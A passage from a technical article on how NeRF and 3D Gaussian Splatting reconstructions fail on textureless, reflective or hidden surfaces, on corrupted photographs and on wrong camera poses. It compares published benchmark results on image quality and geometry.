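The explanation is weaker for shiny objects, because even their true surfaces need colours that change abruptly with viewing direction. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) extracted a mesh from a trained NeRF and found artefacts, especially where colour depended strongly on direction.

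It also does not carry over directly to 3DGS, which has no such network. The colour of one ellipsoid can change only gradually with direction, but *Revisiting Photometric Ambiguity for Accurate Gaussian-Splatting Surface Reconstruction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around that limit. The loss constrains only the blended colour of a pixel, so redundant ellipsoids can imitate a change of colour by covering and uncovering one another as the camera moves, without a correct surface.

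### Two cameras and a white wall

Suppose two cameras stand one metre apart and face a blank white wall four metres away. The wall fills both photographs, and every pixel is 0.9 in red, green and blue. A white wall at two metres would produce the same photographs, and so would a wavy wall or a thick white fog. In each case the weights along every ray add up to 1 and every colour is 0.9.

Training cannot choose among these shapes. When something eventually stops the ray, the weights behind segment k add up to the transmittance just behind it, and the derivative from the previous section becomes

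$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial(\sigma_k\delta_k)} = 0.9\,T_{k+1} - 0.9\sum_{i>k} w_i = 0$$

The loss and its gradient are both zero, so the position of the wall depends on the network's starting weights and on whatever shapes the network represents most easily.

More photographs of the blank part do not help determine its shape. *When is the Shape of a Scene Unique Given its Light-Field* (Baker, Sim and Kanade, 2003) proves that, given every possible photograph of a matte scene, matching between views leaves the shape ambiguous if and only if an extended region has constant colour and brightness.

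Now hammer a nail into the wall, halfway between the cameras, with a dark head one centimetre wide. If the focal length is 800 pixels, the nail appears 100 pixels right of centre in the left photograph and 100 pixels left of centre in the right one. Its depth is the focal length times the distance between the cameras, divided by the shift:

$$\frac{800 \times 1}{100 + 100} = 4 \text{ metres}$$

A matte wall at two metres no longer fits, because it would need two spots that each look dark from one camera and white from the other. A NeRF can have such spots because its colours can depend on viewing direction. The two cameras see each spot from directions 28 degrees apart, and a smooth function can easily go from dark to white over that angle.

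With a row of cameras one centimetre apart, the spot would have to turn white between one camera and the next, as the viewing direction changes by about 0.3 degrees. NeRF's network can hardly represent such an abrupt change, so the wall at four metres fits better. The protection that Zhang and colleagues described therefore depends on photographs from many directions.

### Few or clustered photographs

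With only a few photographs, or many from almost the same place, a model can fit each one nearly independently. One easy way is to put density close to a camera. A coloured blob a few centimetres from one lens covers many of that camera's pixels and may lie outside every other camera's view, so it doesn't affect how well the model fits the other photographs. The blob appears as a floater, hanging in mid-air, when the scene is rendered from another viewpoint.

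In *The Role of Initialization in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, Desiatov and Sattler (2026) measured how much the choice of test views matters. They trained 3DGS models on 15 indoor scenes from ScanNet++, a collection of photographs with matching laser scans. One common variant averaged 33.2 dB on held-out photographs from the training camera path, but 22.4 dB on the collection's official test photographs, which were taken away from that path. The difference corresponds to about twelve times the squared error. A test set drawn from the training path misses these larger errors in views away from it.

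### Surfaces without texture

Blank surfaces are hard to reconstruct even from many photographs. Structure from motion finds few points to match on a white wall, so a 3DGS model starts with few ellipsoids there, and the loss provides little information about where to add more. *QuickSplat* (2025) reports that methods trained only on photometric error can turn such walls into curved surfaces with floating pieces.

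A reconstruction can also produce good images while parts of its geometry are missing. *Generating Synthetic Stereo Datasets using 3D Gaussian Splatting and Expert Knowledge Transfer* (2025) compared three variants of Gaussian splatting designed for better geometry. All three produced attractive images, but one left holes in textureless areas, and the one with the cleanest geometry omitted the back wall of the room.

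Outer space is an extreme case of a blank background. De Smijter, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2025), in *On the Geometric Accuracy of Implicit and Primitive-based Representations*, trained models on 100 synthetic images of a satellite against black sky, taken from nearly all around it. They rendered depth maps and compared the outline of the regions shown as near with the satellite's true outline. For 3DGS, 47% of the pixels that the model marked as satellite lay outside the true outline. For K-Planes, a NeRF variant that stores features in flat grids, the figure was 81%. Training fails to remove black density in front of black sky for the same reason that it fails to remove a white blob in front of a white wall. The lighting also varied between images, which may have added to the errors, and the outlines are a rough measure of geometry because the dataset doesn't include the satellite's true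 3D shape.

### Mirrors and glass

Photographs taken in front of a flat mirror are consistent with a false geometry. If a lamp stands one metre in front of the mirror, the reflected rays reach every camera in the room exactly as if they came from a lamp one metre behind the glass. Matching between photographs therefore places the reflected lamp behind the mirror. The easiest model to fit is a window into a second, reversed room, with no density at the mirror itself. To model the real surface, the network would need to learn colours that change sharply with viewing direction at every point of the glass. Only photographs from the side or from behind the mirror would show that the second room does not exist.

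A lamp reflected in a curved mirror appears to change position as the camera moves, so no fixed point fits all the photographs, and density tends to smear. Highlights cause a smaller version of the same problem. *PolarGS* (2025) reports that in reflective regions, ellipsoids tend to represent the highlights instead of the surface, which leaves meshes incomplete.

Clear glass has a real surface that contributes almost nothing to the image. Suppose a pane at 2 metres stops 8% of the light and a wall stands at 5 metres. The expected depth is 0.08 × 2 + 0.92 × 5 = 4.76 metres, and the median depth, where transmittance drops below one half, is 5 metres. Both estimates miss the pane, which is dangerous for a robot moving near it. If the model made the pane opaque enough to show up in these estimates, the pane would hide the wall and would have to reproduce the wall's colours.

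*Geometry Gaussians* (Zhou, Baieri and Lähner, 2026) avoids this compromise by giving each ellipsoid a second opacity. The original opacity determines colour, and the new one determines depth and the direction a surface faces. A pane can then have low colour opacity and high geometric opacity. Where the two resulting depths disagree, the method treats the surface as transparent. It takes the pane's position from networks trained to estimate depth, because the photographs cannot supply it. Zhou and colleagues report better geometry and images than other rasterising methods, which project ellipsoids onto the image without tracing rays. Methods that trace rays through the glass performed similarly but took several times as long to train.

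Laser scanners also miss shiny and transparent surfaces, so a scan is an imperfect reference for them. When Desiatov and Sattler started 3DGS from laser points alone, one variant reached a precision of 50%. When they mixed in points from structure from motion to improve the images, precision dropped to 28%, because the added points made the model more likely to fill in regions behind reflective and transparent surfaces.

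### Hidden interiors

In a dense tree, leaves and fruit hide what lies behind them in most photographs. If a plum is visible in only five of 300 images, only those five can help to fit it, because transmittance to the plum is near zero in the other 295.

In *From Implicit Ambiguity to Explicit Solidity* (January 2026), Zhao, Geipel and Kusnierek examined the consequences by counting fruit. They reconstructed three synthetic orchard scenes, each with 300 views, exact camera poses and perfect masks showing which pixels were fruit. They used two NeRF methods, FruitNeRF and InvNeRF-Seg, and SVRaster, which stores the scene in small cubes of varying size, without a neural network. In this study, SVRaster started from structure-from-motion points. After each reconstruction, a clustering program grouped the fruit points and counted the groups.

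| Scene | True count | FruitNeRF | InvNeRF-Seg | SVRaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach, well separated | 152 | 148 | 148 | 150 |
| Apple, partly hidden | 283 | 287 | 281 | 282 |
| Plum, dense | 745 | 661 | 662 | 714 |

The methods gave nearly equal counts except where the fruit was dense. In the plum tree, both NeRF methods counted about 89% of the true number and SVRaster counted 96%. The NeRF reconstructions had hollow interiors, and stray density joined neighbouring plums, so the program merged them. InvNeRF-Seg produced better images and much better masks than FruitNeRF but counted only one more plum.

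Zhao and colleagues also replaced the perfect masks with ones from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program for outlining objects. These masks missed 56% of the visible fruit surface. With them, FruitNeRF counted 315 plums and SVRaster counted 450. Zhao and colleagues conclude that NeRFs are fundamentally ill-suited to crowded scenes, but the experiment does not isolate the neural network as the cause, because SVRaster also had a different starting point and extracted fruit differently. FruitNeRF kept only one point per ray, which discards fruit behind the first surface, although InvNeRF-Seg kept all the points and did no better.

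The scores are totals, so false fruits can make up for missed ones, as in the apple count of 287. Zhao and colleagues also report that SVRaster's reconstruction occupied about a hundred times the volume of the others. They measured the volume of the smallest convex shape around all the points, which is the same for a hollow tree as for a full one, so the comparison is of little use for judging interiors.

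### When image scores and geometry disagree

Desiatov and Sattler provide the clearest recent case in which image scores and geometry scores rank methods differently. They compared five rules for adding ellipsoids to a 3DGS model during training. Each rule had the same limit on the number of ellipsoids and the same starting points from structure from motion. They scored images from viewpoints away from the camera path and compared surfaces with laser scans at a tolerance of 5 centimetres.

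| Rule for adding ellipsoids | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDHFR: favours edges in the images | 23.0 | 0.233 | 19% | 59% | 27% |
| RevDGS: favours pixels with large errors | 22.4 | 0.257 | 34% | 53% | 40% |
| AbsGS: corrected version of the original rule | 22.4 | 0.249 | 29% | 43% | 34% |
| Original 3DGS | 22.3 | 0.253 | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| MCMC: adds random movement | 22.0 | 0.249 | 18% | 55% | 26% |

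IDHFR scored best on every image metric, but four fifths of its surface points were more than 5 centimetres from the scan. RevDGS had the best geometry and the worst LPIPS. MCMC had both the lowest PSNR and the lowest F1, so worse images did not always come with better geometry. Desiatov and Sattler suggest that rules that produce weaker images often keep better geometry because they stay closer to the starting points.

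In the satellite experiment, the method with the higher PSNR did not always produce the more accurate outline. Convex splatting, which replaces the ellipsoids of 3DGS with flat-sided solids, had a slightly higher PSNR than 3DGS, 22.5 dB against 22.2 dB. But its outline overlapped less with the true one. The ratio of shared to combined area was 0.37, compared with 0.48 for 3DGS. De Smijter and colleagues also tested a 3DGS variant with an extra code for the lighting in each image. Fitting the code to the test image raised PSNR to 25.2 dB, but the overlap was only 0.53.

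No kind of representation has the best geometry for every scene. K-Planes did far worse than 3DGS on the satellite, but Zieliński and colleagues found that two NeRFs did better than 3DGS on household objects. They took 274 images of each scene with a camera on a robot arm and scored the models at a tolerance of 2 millimetres. Nerfacto, a NeRF that combines several later improvements, had an F1 of 0.48, against 0.40 for Instant-NGP and 0.36 for 3DGS. SVRaster had the highest F1, 0.58.

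Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers extract points from their models in different ways. *PLS-GS* (2026), for example, uses the centres of the ellipsoids and warns against comparing its figures with those taken from meshes. A model with more points is also more likely to have one near each scan point. In the benchmark of Zieliński and colleagues, a method that renders triangles had the highest recall (0.70) and the lowest precision (0.23).

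Image scores can hide bad geometry when, as some researchers do, the camera pose of a test view is adjusted to get the best match before scoring. *G3Splat* (2025) avoids this because the adjustment can compensate for an inaccurate reconstruction.

### Assumptions about shape

Photographs alone do not determine the shape, so every remedy adds other information. The simplest addition is the object's outline in each image. *VisDom* (2026) confines a model built from a few cameras to the visual hull, the largest shape consistent with those outlines. With four to nine cameras, Instant-NGP with this constraint averaged 29.4 dB on one set of objects, against 19.6 dB for an earlier NeRF method. On footage of people, the earlier method scored slightly higher. The approach needs a clean separation of object from background, and it cannot recover the hollow of a bowl.

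*RegNeRF* (Niemeyer, Barron and colleagues, 2021) assumes that surfaces are mostly smooth. It renders small patches from positions where no camera stood and penalises differences in depth between neighbouring pixels. This rules out the wavy version of the white wall, but not the flat wall at two metres. It also penalises real jumps in depth, such as those around railings.

*FreeNeRF* (Yang, Pavone and Wang, 2023) instead hid the high-frequency components of the positional encoding at the start of training and revealed them gradually, so the network had to find a coarse shape before it could fit details. It also penalised density close to the cameras, which removes many floaters but assumes that the space there is empty.

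Other remedies target the link between colour and shape. In *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2023) render images from the density alone, calculating colours directly instead of learning them. The density must then reproduce the photographs without a flexible colour network to compensate for its errors.

Li and colleagues penalise differences in colour among the ellipsoids along a ray:

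$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i w_i \lVert \mathbf{c}_i - C \rVert^2$$

This penalty is about 0.16 for the ray in the previous section that passes through grey haze, a red board and a blue wall, and zero for a single opaque surface of purplish red. It therefore favours a single surface, which is usually right in a furnished room but would be wrong in that example. For the white wall, the penalty is zero whatever the shape.

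Surface-based fields go further and remove the option of fog. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *NeuS*, trained a signed distance field f from photographs by converting distance into opacity:

$$\alpha_i = \max\left(\frac{\Phi(f_i) - \Phi(f_{i+1})}{\Phi(f_i)},\, 0\right), \qquad \Phi(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-sf}}$$

Here fᵢ and fᵢ₊₁ are the distances at the two ends of a segment, and s controls how sharp the surface is. With s = 100 per metre, a segment that runs from 5 centimetres in front of a surface to 5 centimetres behind it has an opacity of 0.993. A segment that ends 15 centimetres in front of the surface has an opacity of less than a millionth. Nearly all the weight falls at the surface, so the expected depth reliably measures where the model's surface is. The method assumes solid objects with an inside and an outside, so it suits a statue better than smoke or hair. *Geo-NVS-w* (2026)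 uses a signed distance field for the foreground and keeps an ordinary NeRF for the background.

*2D Gaussian Splatting* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made a similar change to 3DGS by flattening the ellipsoids into discs. In tests by Zieliński and colleagues, points from the discs lay 3.2 millimetres from the scan on average, compared with 5.2 for 3DGS. But the discs left more gaps, with a recall at 2 millimetres of 0.28, compared with 0.37 for 3DGS.

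### Depth from another source

None of these assumptions puts the white wall at four metres. A depth measurement does, and many methods add a term for it to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{photo}} + \lambda \sum_r \lvert D(r) - D_{\text{prior}}(r) \rvert$$

D(r) is the rendered depth of a ray, D_prior(r) is the depth from the other source, and λ sets how much that source counts. The term works best together with a surface assumption, because on its own it does not rule out two half-transparent walls. A ray with half its density at 3 metres and half at 5 has an expected depth of 4, the same as a ray that hits a single solid wall at 4 metres.

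The depth can come from a laser scanner, from the sparse points of structure from motion, or from a network that estimates depth from a single image. Such networks are convenient but less reliable. According to Zhou and colleagues, the networks' estimates are plausible locally but often wrong about the distances between objects. Zhou and colleagues' method rescales and shifts each estimate to match the reconstruction, using only pixels where the surface seems opaque, and gives less weight to estimates that still fit badly. PolarGS instead collects more physical evidence, using cameras that record the polarisation of light.

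Depth can also supply the starting points. Desiatov and Sattler estimated depth for each photograph, aligned the estimates with the structure-from-motion points and started 3DGS from the resulting dense cloud. For IDHFR, F1 rose from 27% to 53%, about the same as with laser points, but PSNR rose by only 0.3 dB, so image scores alone would barely have shown the improvement in geometry. Part of the F1 gain may come from leaving out structure-from-motion points behind glass, where the laser scans have no data.

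### Content that no camera saw

A diffusion model is a network trained on large numbers of images to turn noise or damaged pictures into plausible ones. *Difix3D+* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to repair renderings. The method renders a reconstruction from positions slightly away from where the photographs were taken, removes floaters and blur with the diffusion model, and adds the cleaned images to the training set. It then repeats this from positions further away. It can also clean the final renderings, which changes the images but not the 3D model.

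This kind of repair mixes content supported by photographs with content the diffusion model invents. The diffusion model can remove a floater in front of a surface that several photographs show, and the result is still tied to evidence. But it also fills in surfaces that no photograph shows, such as the back of a sofa, as a generalisable model would. Once the cleaned images join the training set, the photometric loss treats invented and photographed pixels alike, and the finished model does not record which were which, so a smooth, complete surface may be less trustworthy than a ragged one.

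Some methods leave gaps on purpose. *G²SR* (2026) builds a 3DGS model from three photographs and discards ellipsoids whose positions are inconsistent between views, to avoid inventing structure that would make the geometry less accurate. It covered 85.8% of the pixels on one set of indoor scenes and 73.1% on another, while most competing methods covered more than 94%. Its PSNR was 4 to 6 dB lower than that of the best competing method, even though the score counted only the pixels each method had filled. More photographs can fill the gaps with observed surfaces.

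## Noise, blur, fog and wrong camera poses

Damaged photographs or wrong camera poses can spoil a reconstruction even when nothing in the scene moves. Researchers call such damage corruption. Objects that move between photographs, and changes meant to mislead the model, are separate problems.

Liu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *RealX3D*, describe most kinds of image damage with one formula:

$$I = \mathcal{B}\,[\,T \cdot J + A\,] + n$$

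J is the clean image and I is the photograph. T is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera, and A is stray light, such as light that fog scatters into the lens. ℬ is blur and n is sensor noise. Taking more photographs reduces the effect of n much more than the effects of the other terms.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose a matte point appears in 25 photographs, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The squared loss is smallest when the model gives the point the average of the 25 recorded values. If the noise has a mean of zero and is independent between photographs, that average has a typical error of 0.1/√25 = 0.02. The model would then score 20 dB against its own noisy photographs and 34 dB against clean ones. The 3DGS loss consists mostly of absolute differences, so it favours the median, which is also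 close to the true value if the noise is symmetrical.

In practice the noise averages out only partly. If a point appears in only three photographs, more than half of the noise remains. The model can also fit the noise in each photograph separately, by letting colours change with viewing direction or by placing small floaters near a camera.

Noise can also have a nonzero mean. A white pixel cannot get brighter, so noise can only darken it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, its average recorded value is 0.96 instead of 1, however many photographs there are. Near black, noise brightens pixels on average, which is one reason dark photographs are difficult. RawNeRF (2022) trains on the sensor's raw measurements, before the camera's software has processed them into an ordinary image.

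Blur from a badly focused lens affects every photograph in much the same way. If a thin dark cable appears as a wide grey smear in all of them, the model that fits them best will also show a wide grey smear. Motion blur varies more, because its direction and length depend on how the camera moved during each exposure, so comparing photographs can reveal some of the detail missing from each one.

Fog changes colours according to distance. The usual formula for a surface at distance z is

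$$I = J\,e^{-\beta z} + B\,(1 - e^{-\beta z})$$

where β is the thickness of the fog and B its brightness. With β = 0.2 per metre and B = 0.8, a dark surface of brightness 0.2 looks like 0.31 from one metre away and 0.58 from five metres. A NeRF can reproduce this exactly by filling the air with a density of 0.2 per metre, because the formula is the same as its own rendering rule. But the expected depth of a wall five metres away is then only 3.2 metres, and the median depth is 3.5 metres. The model has represented the fog correctly, and both of the usual depth estimates land in mid-air.

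Liu and colleagues point out that the formula ignores the light that smoke absorbs between the lamp and the surface, and that light in real smoke often scatters more than once.

### An early benchmark

In the 2024 workshop paper *Benchmarking Robustness in Neural Radiance Fields*, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how much image corruption affects NeRF-type methods. They made two test sets by corrupting the training images of existing ones, while keeping the camera poses correct. LLFF-C has eight real scenes, photographed from roughly one side, with nine kinds of corruption. Blender-C has eight synthetic objects, each with 100 training images from a hemisphere of cameras. Fog and focus blur depend on each pixel's true depth in Blender-C but are flat image effects in LLFF-C. Each corruption has three severity levels, and the scores are averages over all three.

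They tested three scene-specific methods (NeRF, Mip-NeRF and Plenoxels) and three generalisable ones (MVSNeRF, IBRNet and GPNR), but not 3DGS. The table gives PSNR in decibels on LLFF-C for three of these six methods. IBRNet was applied directly to each new scene.

| Corruption | NeRF | Plenoxels | IBRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.68 | 27.45 | 25.71 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.32 | 20.72 | 21.88 |
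| Shot noise (random photon counts) | 23.74 | 20.31 | 21.36 |
| Impulse noise (stray black or white pixels) | 24.04 | 17.71 | 22.05 |
| Defocus blur | 20.84 | 20.45 | 20.54 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 22.26 | 21.91 | 21.77 |
| Motion blur | 19.20 | 19.20 | 19.39 |
| Fog | 11.87 | 12.44 | 13.74 |
| Pixelation | 24.28 | 23.81 | 23.35 |
| JPEG compression | 25.29 | 24.78 | 23.91 |

Gaussian noise roughly doubled NeRF's squared error, motion blur multiplied it by seven, and fog multiplied it by 38. This ranking fits the account above, although the severities of different corruptions are not on a common scale. Plenoxels, which stores the scene in a grid without a network, lost 6.7 dB to Gaussian noise, twice as much as NeRF, but the two were almost level under every kind of blur. This is likely because a network learns smooth patterns first, which helps it average out noise, while a grid can store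 the noise cell by cell. Neither method can correct an error that all the photographs share.

On Blender-C, Gaussian noise did more harm, and NeRF's PSNR fell from 30.98 to 22.02 dB. Clipping may explain part of this, since these objects usually stand on a white background, which noise can only darken.

None of the six methods resisted corruption well. MVSNeRF had the smallest relative drop, but only because it scored just 17.03 dB on clean images. Wang and colleagues also tried several possible remedies:

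- **Larger feature encoders.** Retraining IBRNet with five different encoders, the networks that turn photographs into features, changed its average PSNR by only about 0.2 dB, although the largest needed more than 16 times the computation of the smallest.
- **Fine-tuning on the new scene.** With clean photographs this raised IBRNet from 25.71 to 27.80 dB. With defocus blur it lowered the score from 20.54 to 19.67 dB, and with fog from 13.74 to 13.33 dB, because the network adapted to the damage. MVSNeRF, which started from a much lower level, still improved.
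- **Data augmentation.** Image classifiers often become more robust when they train on artificially altered images. AugMix, a mild technique of this kind, lowered IBRNet's score by 0.35 dB on clean images and 0.13 dB on corrupted ones. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the altered photographs no longer show any possible 3D scene, so the views do not agree with one another.

### What a score against clean photographs measures

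Wang and colleagues trained models on corrupted photographs but compared the results with clean ones. This is the right test for a method meant to remove fog, but it penalises a model that reproduces the fog accurately, even if its geometry is correct. NeRF's 11.87 dB in fog corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the full brightness range, which fog alone could easily produce. Scoring the same model against foggy test photographs as well would show how much of the error comes from the fog and how much from bad reconstruction.

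RealX3D helps to make this distinction for 3DGS. Liu and colleagues mounted a camera on rails in 15 indoor rooms and photographed the same path twice, once in good conditions and once with less light, smoke or a misfocused lens. For the low-light photographs, the shutter let in a fortieth as much light as for the clean ones. Plain 3DGS scored 6.58 dB at the training positions and 6.66 dB at new ones, both against the well-lit photographs. If the model had failed to generalise, the second score should have been clearly lower, so the model seems mostly to have reproduced a dark room as dark.

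Wang and colleagues' benchmark therefore provides little evidence about geometry. They show that corruption visibly damaged a mesh from a trained NeRF, but they did not measure any surfaces. They also noticed that Plenoxels sometimes needed far more memory on corrupted data because it had put density in empty space. This is direct evidence of floaters, though only for one method.

### Repairing the photographs or modelling the damage

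One remedy is to clean each photograph before training, which Wang and colleagues did with Restormer, an image restoration network. For NeRF on LLFF-C, this raised PSNR under defocus blur from 20.84 to 22.44 dB but barely helped with Gaussian noise. With shot noise, PSNR fell from 23.74 to 20.49 dB because the restored images were blurrier than the noisy ones. With motion blur, PSNR fell slightly while LPIPS improved, probably because the network sharpened some parts of the images and not others, so the images no longer matched.

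The alternative is to leave the photographs unchanged and add the damage to the rendering. Deblur-NeRF learns a sharp scene together with an estimate of the blur in each photograph. It applies that blur to its rendering before comparing it with the photograph, so the scene itself can stay sharp. On LLFF-C, this raised the score under motion blur from 19.20 to 23.10 dB. It did not improve the score under defocus blur (20.69 dB), presumably because that blur looked the same in every view, so a blurry scene would fit the photographs equally well.

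These gains are smaller on harder data. The next table compares the PSNR of new views on RealX3D from plain 3DGS and from the best specialised method that Liu and colleagues tested in each condition.

| Condition | Plain 3DGS | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Low light | 6.66 | 15.57 (LITA-GS) |
| Low light, exposure varying between photographs | 7.39 | 15.83 (LITA-GS) |
| Smoke | 9.76 | 10.78 (Watersplatting) |
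| Strong motion blur | 19.41 | 20.32 (DeBlurring-3DGS) |
| Strong defocus blur | 19.79 | 20.58 (BAGS) |

Low-light methods gained about 9 dB, probably mostly by brightening the picture, and they often left wrong colours. For both kinds of blur, three of the five deblurring methods did worse than plain 3DGS. Liu and colleagues suggest that the deblurring methods assume particular kinds of blur and fail on others. They produced the motion blur in RealX3D by averaging 64 rendered views along a short camera path, so it is partly artificial. Two of the four methods that model smoke or murky water also did worse than plain 3DGS.

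A 2026 competition used scenes from the same dataset and had much better results. *NTIRE 2026 3D Restoration and Reconstruction in Real-world Adverse Conditions* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33 teams submitted valid entries. The best scores were 23.38 dB in low light and 20.21 dB in smoke. The top three smoke entries all used a general-purpose image generator, either GPT-Image-1.5 or Nano Banana Pro, to clean each photograph, then fitted a 3DGS model to the cleaned images.

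The smoke winner, GenSmoke-GS, used a generator instructed to preserve the geometry and layout of each photograph. The generator processed every photograph separately, so invented details could still differ between views. To suppress them, the team limited the model to 100,000 Gaussians. They then repeated the reconstruction 91 times and averaged the rendered images. Averaging removes random errors and raises PSNR, but it leaves 91 models and no single geometry that a robot could use. The organisers supplied correct poses and ranked entries by PSNR alone, so the competition shows that generators can produce much better pictures of smoky rooms, but not whether the surfaces improved.

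Other work trains a generalisable model on damaged images from the start. *DenoiseSplat* (2026) uses pairs of noisy and clean images, with several types and strengths of noise, to train a network that outputs Gaussians.

### Wrong camera poses

All of these tests assume correct poses, which are often impossible to recover from damaged photographs. Liu and colleagues took the poses for RealX3D from the clean photographs because COLMAP could not recover accurate ones from the damaged set. Networks that predict poses in one pass worked better. On a scale of 0 to 100, where higher scores mean smaller pose errors, VGGT fell only from 86 to 83 when the photographs were damaged, though Depth Anything 3 fell from 90 to 60. The damage affected their depth estimates more. The average depth error rose from 6.1 to 13.9 centimetres for VGGT and from 5.3 to 15.6 for Depth Anything 3. These are averages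 over every kind of damage in the dataset, including moving objects and reflections. Liu and colleagues had laser scans of every scene but used them to score only these networks. They scored the NeRF and 3DGS models on images alone.

A small rotation error matters more with distance. If the estimated direction of a camera is wrong by 1 degree, a point 10 metres away shifts sideways by

$$10 \times \tan(1°) \approx 0.17 \text{ metres}$$

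If a camera's estimated orientation is wrong by one degree, a point one metre away shifts by less than 2 centimetres. With a focal length of 800 pixels, the whole image moves by about 14 pixels. An error in the camera's position moves near objects further across the image than distant ones. With the same focal length, a sideways error of 5 centimetres moves an object one metre away by 40 pixels and an object ten metres away by 4.

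Pose errors also change depth. In the earlier example of two cameras and a nail in a white wall, the nail shifts by 200 pixels between the photographs, which puts it four metres away. If the second camera's estimated direction is off by 1 degree, the shift becomes about 186 or 214 pixels, depending on the direction of the error, and the calculated depth becomes 4.3 or 3.7 metres. Using more pixels from the same photograph does not help, because every ray from that camera is wrong in the same way. Adding cameras helps if their errors are independent, but the model then has to fit views that disagree, usually by blurring edges, doubling surfaces or making colours change with viewing direction.

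### Correcting poses during training

The rendered colour of a pixel depends on the camera's pose as well as on the scene, so training can adjust both. Each pose gets a correction of six numbers, three for rotation and three for position, and the program minimises the photometric loss over all of them together with the network's weights Θ:

$$\min_{\Theta,\,P_1,\ldots,P_M} \; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{r} \left\lVert \hat{C}(r;\, \Theta, P_i) - C_i(r) \right\rVert^2$$

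Training can fail to correct a wrong camera pose because it gets stuck in a local minimum, a solution that any small change makes worse although a better one exists elsewhere. Suppose a camera faces a fence whose slats repeat every 10 pixels, and an error in the camera's pose shifts the image by 14 pixels. The nearest good match is 4 pixels away, but it lines up each slat with its neighbour. Training moves the camera there and stops, leaving an error of 10 pixels. Broad patterns, such as the outline of a house, have no such false match nearby.

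BARF, a method from 2021, therefore starts with broad patterns. It multiplies each frequency k of the positional encoding by a weight that depends on a number α, which rises during training:

$$w_k(\alpha) = \begin{cases} 0 & \alpha < k \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos((\alpha - k)\pi)\right) & 0 \le \alpha - k < 1 \\ 1 & \alpha - k \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

At α = 2.5, frequencies 0 and 1 are fully on, frequency 2 has half its weight and all the finer ones are off. The poses can become roughly correct before the network can represent any slats. FreeNeRF uses a similar schedule to get better shapes from few photographs. The schedule makes local minima less likely but cannot rule them out, and a photograph of a blank wall still gives no information about where the camera was.

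*RePose-NeRF* (Srinivasan and Ramachandra, 2025) applied the same idea to the hash grids of Instant-NGP, switching on the coarse grids first. The method represents the surface as a signed distance field and turns it into a mesh. In tests on the synthetic NeRF objects, with random errors added to the correct poses, it averaged a PSNR of 31.6 dB and trained in 26 minutes, compared with 28.9 dB and more than eight and a half hours for BARF.

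RePose-NeRF also claims more accurate poses than BARF. On eight real scenes its average rotation error was lower, 0.40 degrees against 0.57, but on the eight synthetic objects it was higher, 0.34 degrees against 0.19. Its rotation errors were smaller on six of those objects and much larger on the other two. On a model ship its error was 0.88 degrees, nearly twelve times BARF's, yet its images of the ship scored 2.2 dB higher, so better image quality does not prove that the poses are more accurate. The ship's mesh was also the least accurate of the eight, with a Chamfer distance more than three times the average, although the object with the largest pose error had a mesh of about average accuracy.

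Srinivasan and Ramachandra add that the method struggles with pose errors above 15 degrees, and that it does worse with very few photographs.

### Robot data

A robot's photographs usually have several of these problems at once. The robot can only move along certain paths, it estimates its own poses while moving, and it has to separate objects from their background. *Implicit Object Reconstruction With Noisy Data* (Abou-Chakra, Dayoub and Sünderhauf, 2022) tested Instant-NGP under these conditions and, unusually for the time, scored the reconstructed shape instead of the rendered images.

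They fitted a separate NeRF to each object on a table: a laptop, a book, a cup and a potted plant. A mask marks the object's pixels in each photograph. Training matches rays through those pixels to the photograph as usual, ignores rays that another object may block, and pushes density towards zero along rays that show background. For the background rays, it compares the rendering with a random colour that keeps changing. No fixed colour can match it, so leftover density always raises the loss, whereas black density in front of a fixed black background would not.

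With perfect masks, exact poses and cameras spread evenly around the object, the average depth error was 0.2 to 0.8 centimetres. The area shared by the rendered and true outlines was 98% of their combined area. To test realistic conditions, Abou-Chakra and colleagues rebuilt a real table scene on a computer, where the true shape is known, and used a limited camera path. They found that most of the error came from the masks. Replacing the perfect masks with ones from Mask R-CNN, a standard network for outlining objects, doubled the depth error and reduced the overlap by 7 to 12%. Poses from ORB-SLAM3, a program that tracks a moving camera, did less harm, perhaps partly because the training also refined the poses.

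Mask errors average out poorly, even though they vary from photograph to photograph, because a ray wrongly marked as background pushes density towards zero along its whole length, including in solid parts of the object that other photographs show correctly. Measured depth helped somewhat. The experiment used four objects and a 2022 NeRF method, so its numbers do not carry over to 3DGS.

### Noisy distance measurements

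Depth from a laser scanner or depth camera can settle what photographs leave open, but these sensors have noise of their own. For a signed distance field, some of this noise averages out too. Take a query point q at a true distance s from its nearest surface point p, and let **n** be the direction in which the surface faces. If the sensor records p with an error ε, the estimated distance is

$$\tilde{s} = \mathbf{n} \cdot (q - p - \varepsilon) = s - \mathbf{n} \cdot \varepsilon$$

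If ε has a mean of zero, the average of many such estimates is approximately s. The result is not exact because the calculation treats the surface near p as flat.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NoiseSDF2NoiseSDF*, use this to train a network without clean shapes as targets. They take two independently noisy point clouds of the same object. The network predicts distances from the first cloud, and a second network with fixed weights calculates noisy distances from the other. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sets of distances at the same query points. The network cannot predict the random errors in the second cloud, so its best prediction is the average of the noisy distances, which is close to the true distance. For chairs with moderate noise, the overlap between reconstructed and true volume rose from 0.887 for the starting network, which had been trained only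 on clean data, to 0.927. Training with clean targets gave 0.939.

They also simulated the errors of a laser scanner, with noise that grows with distance, missing points and stray readings. The method raised the F1 score from 0.961 to 0.990 at the lowest noise level and from 0.518 to 0.601 at the highest, where much of the surface was still wrong.

This method cannot remove a constant offset, so if a scanner measures every distance slightly short, taking more scans will not correct the error. When Wang and colleagues shifted the average of the noise by 1% of the width of the surrounding cube, the F1 score was 0.524, slightly below the starting network's 0.549. Without the shift, both scored 0.986.

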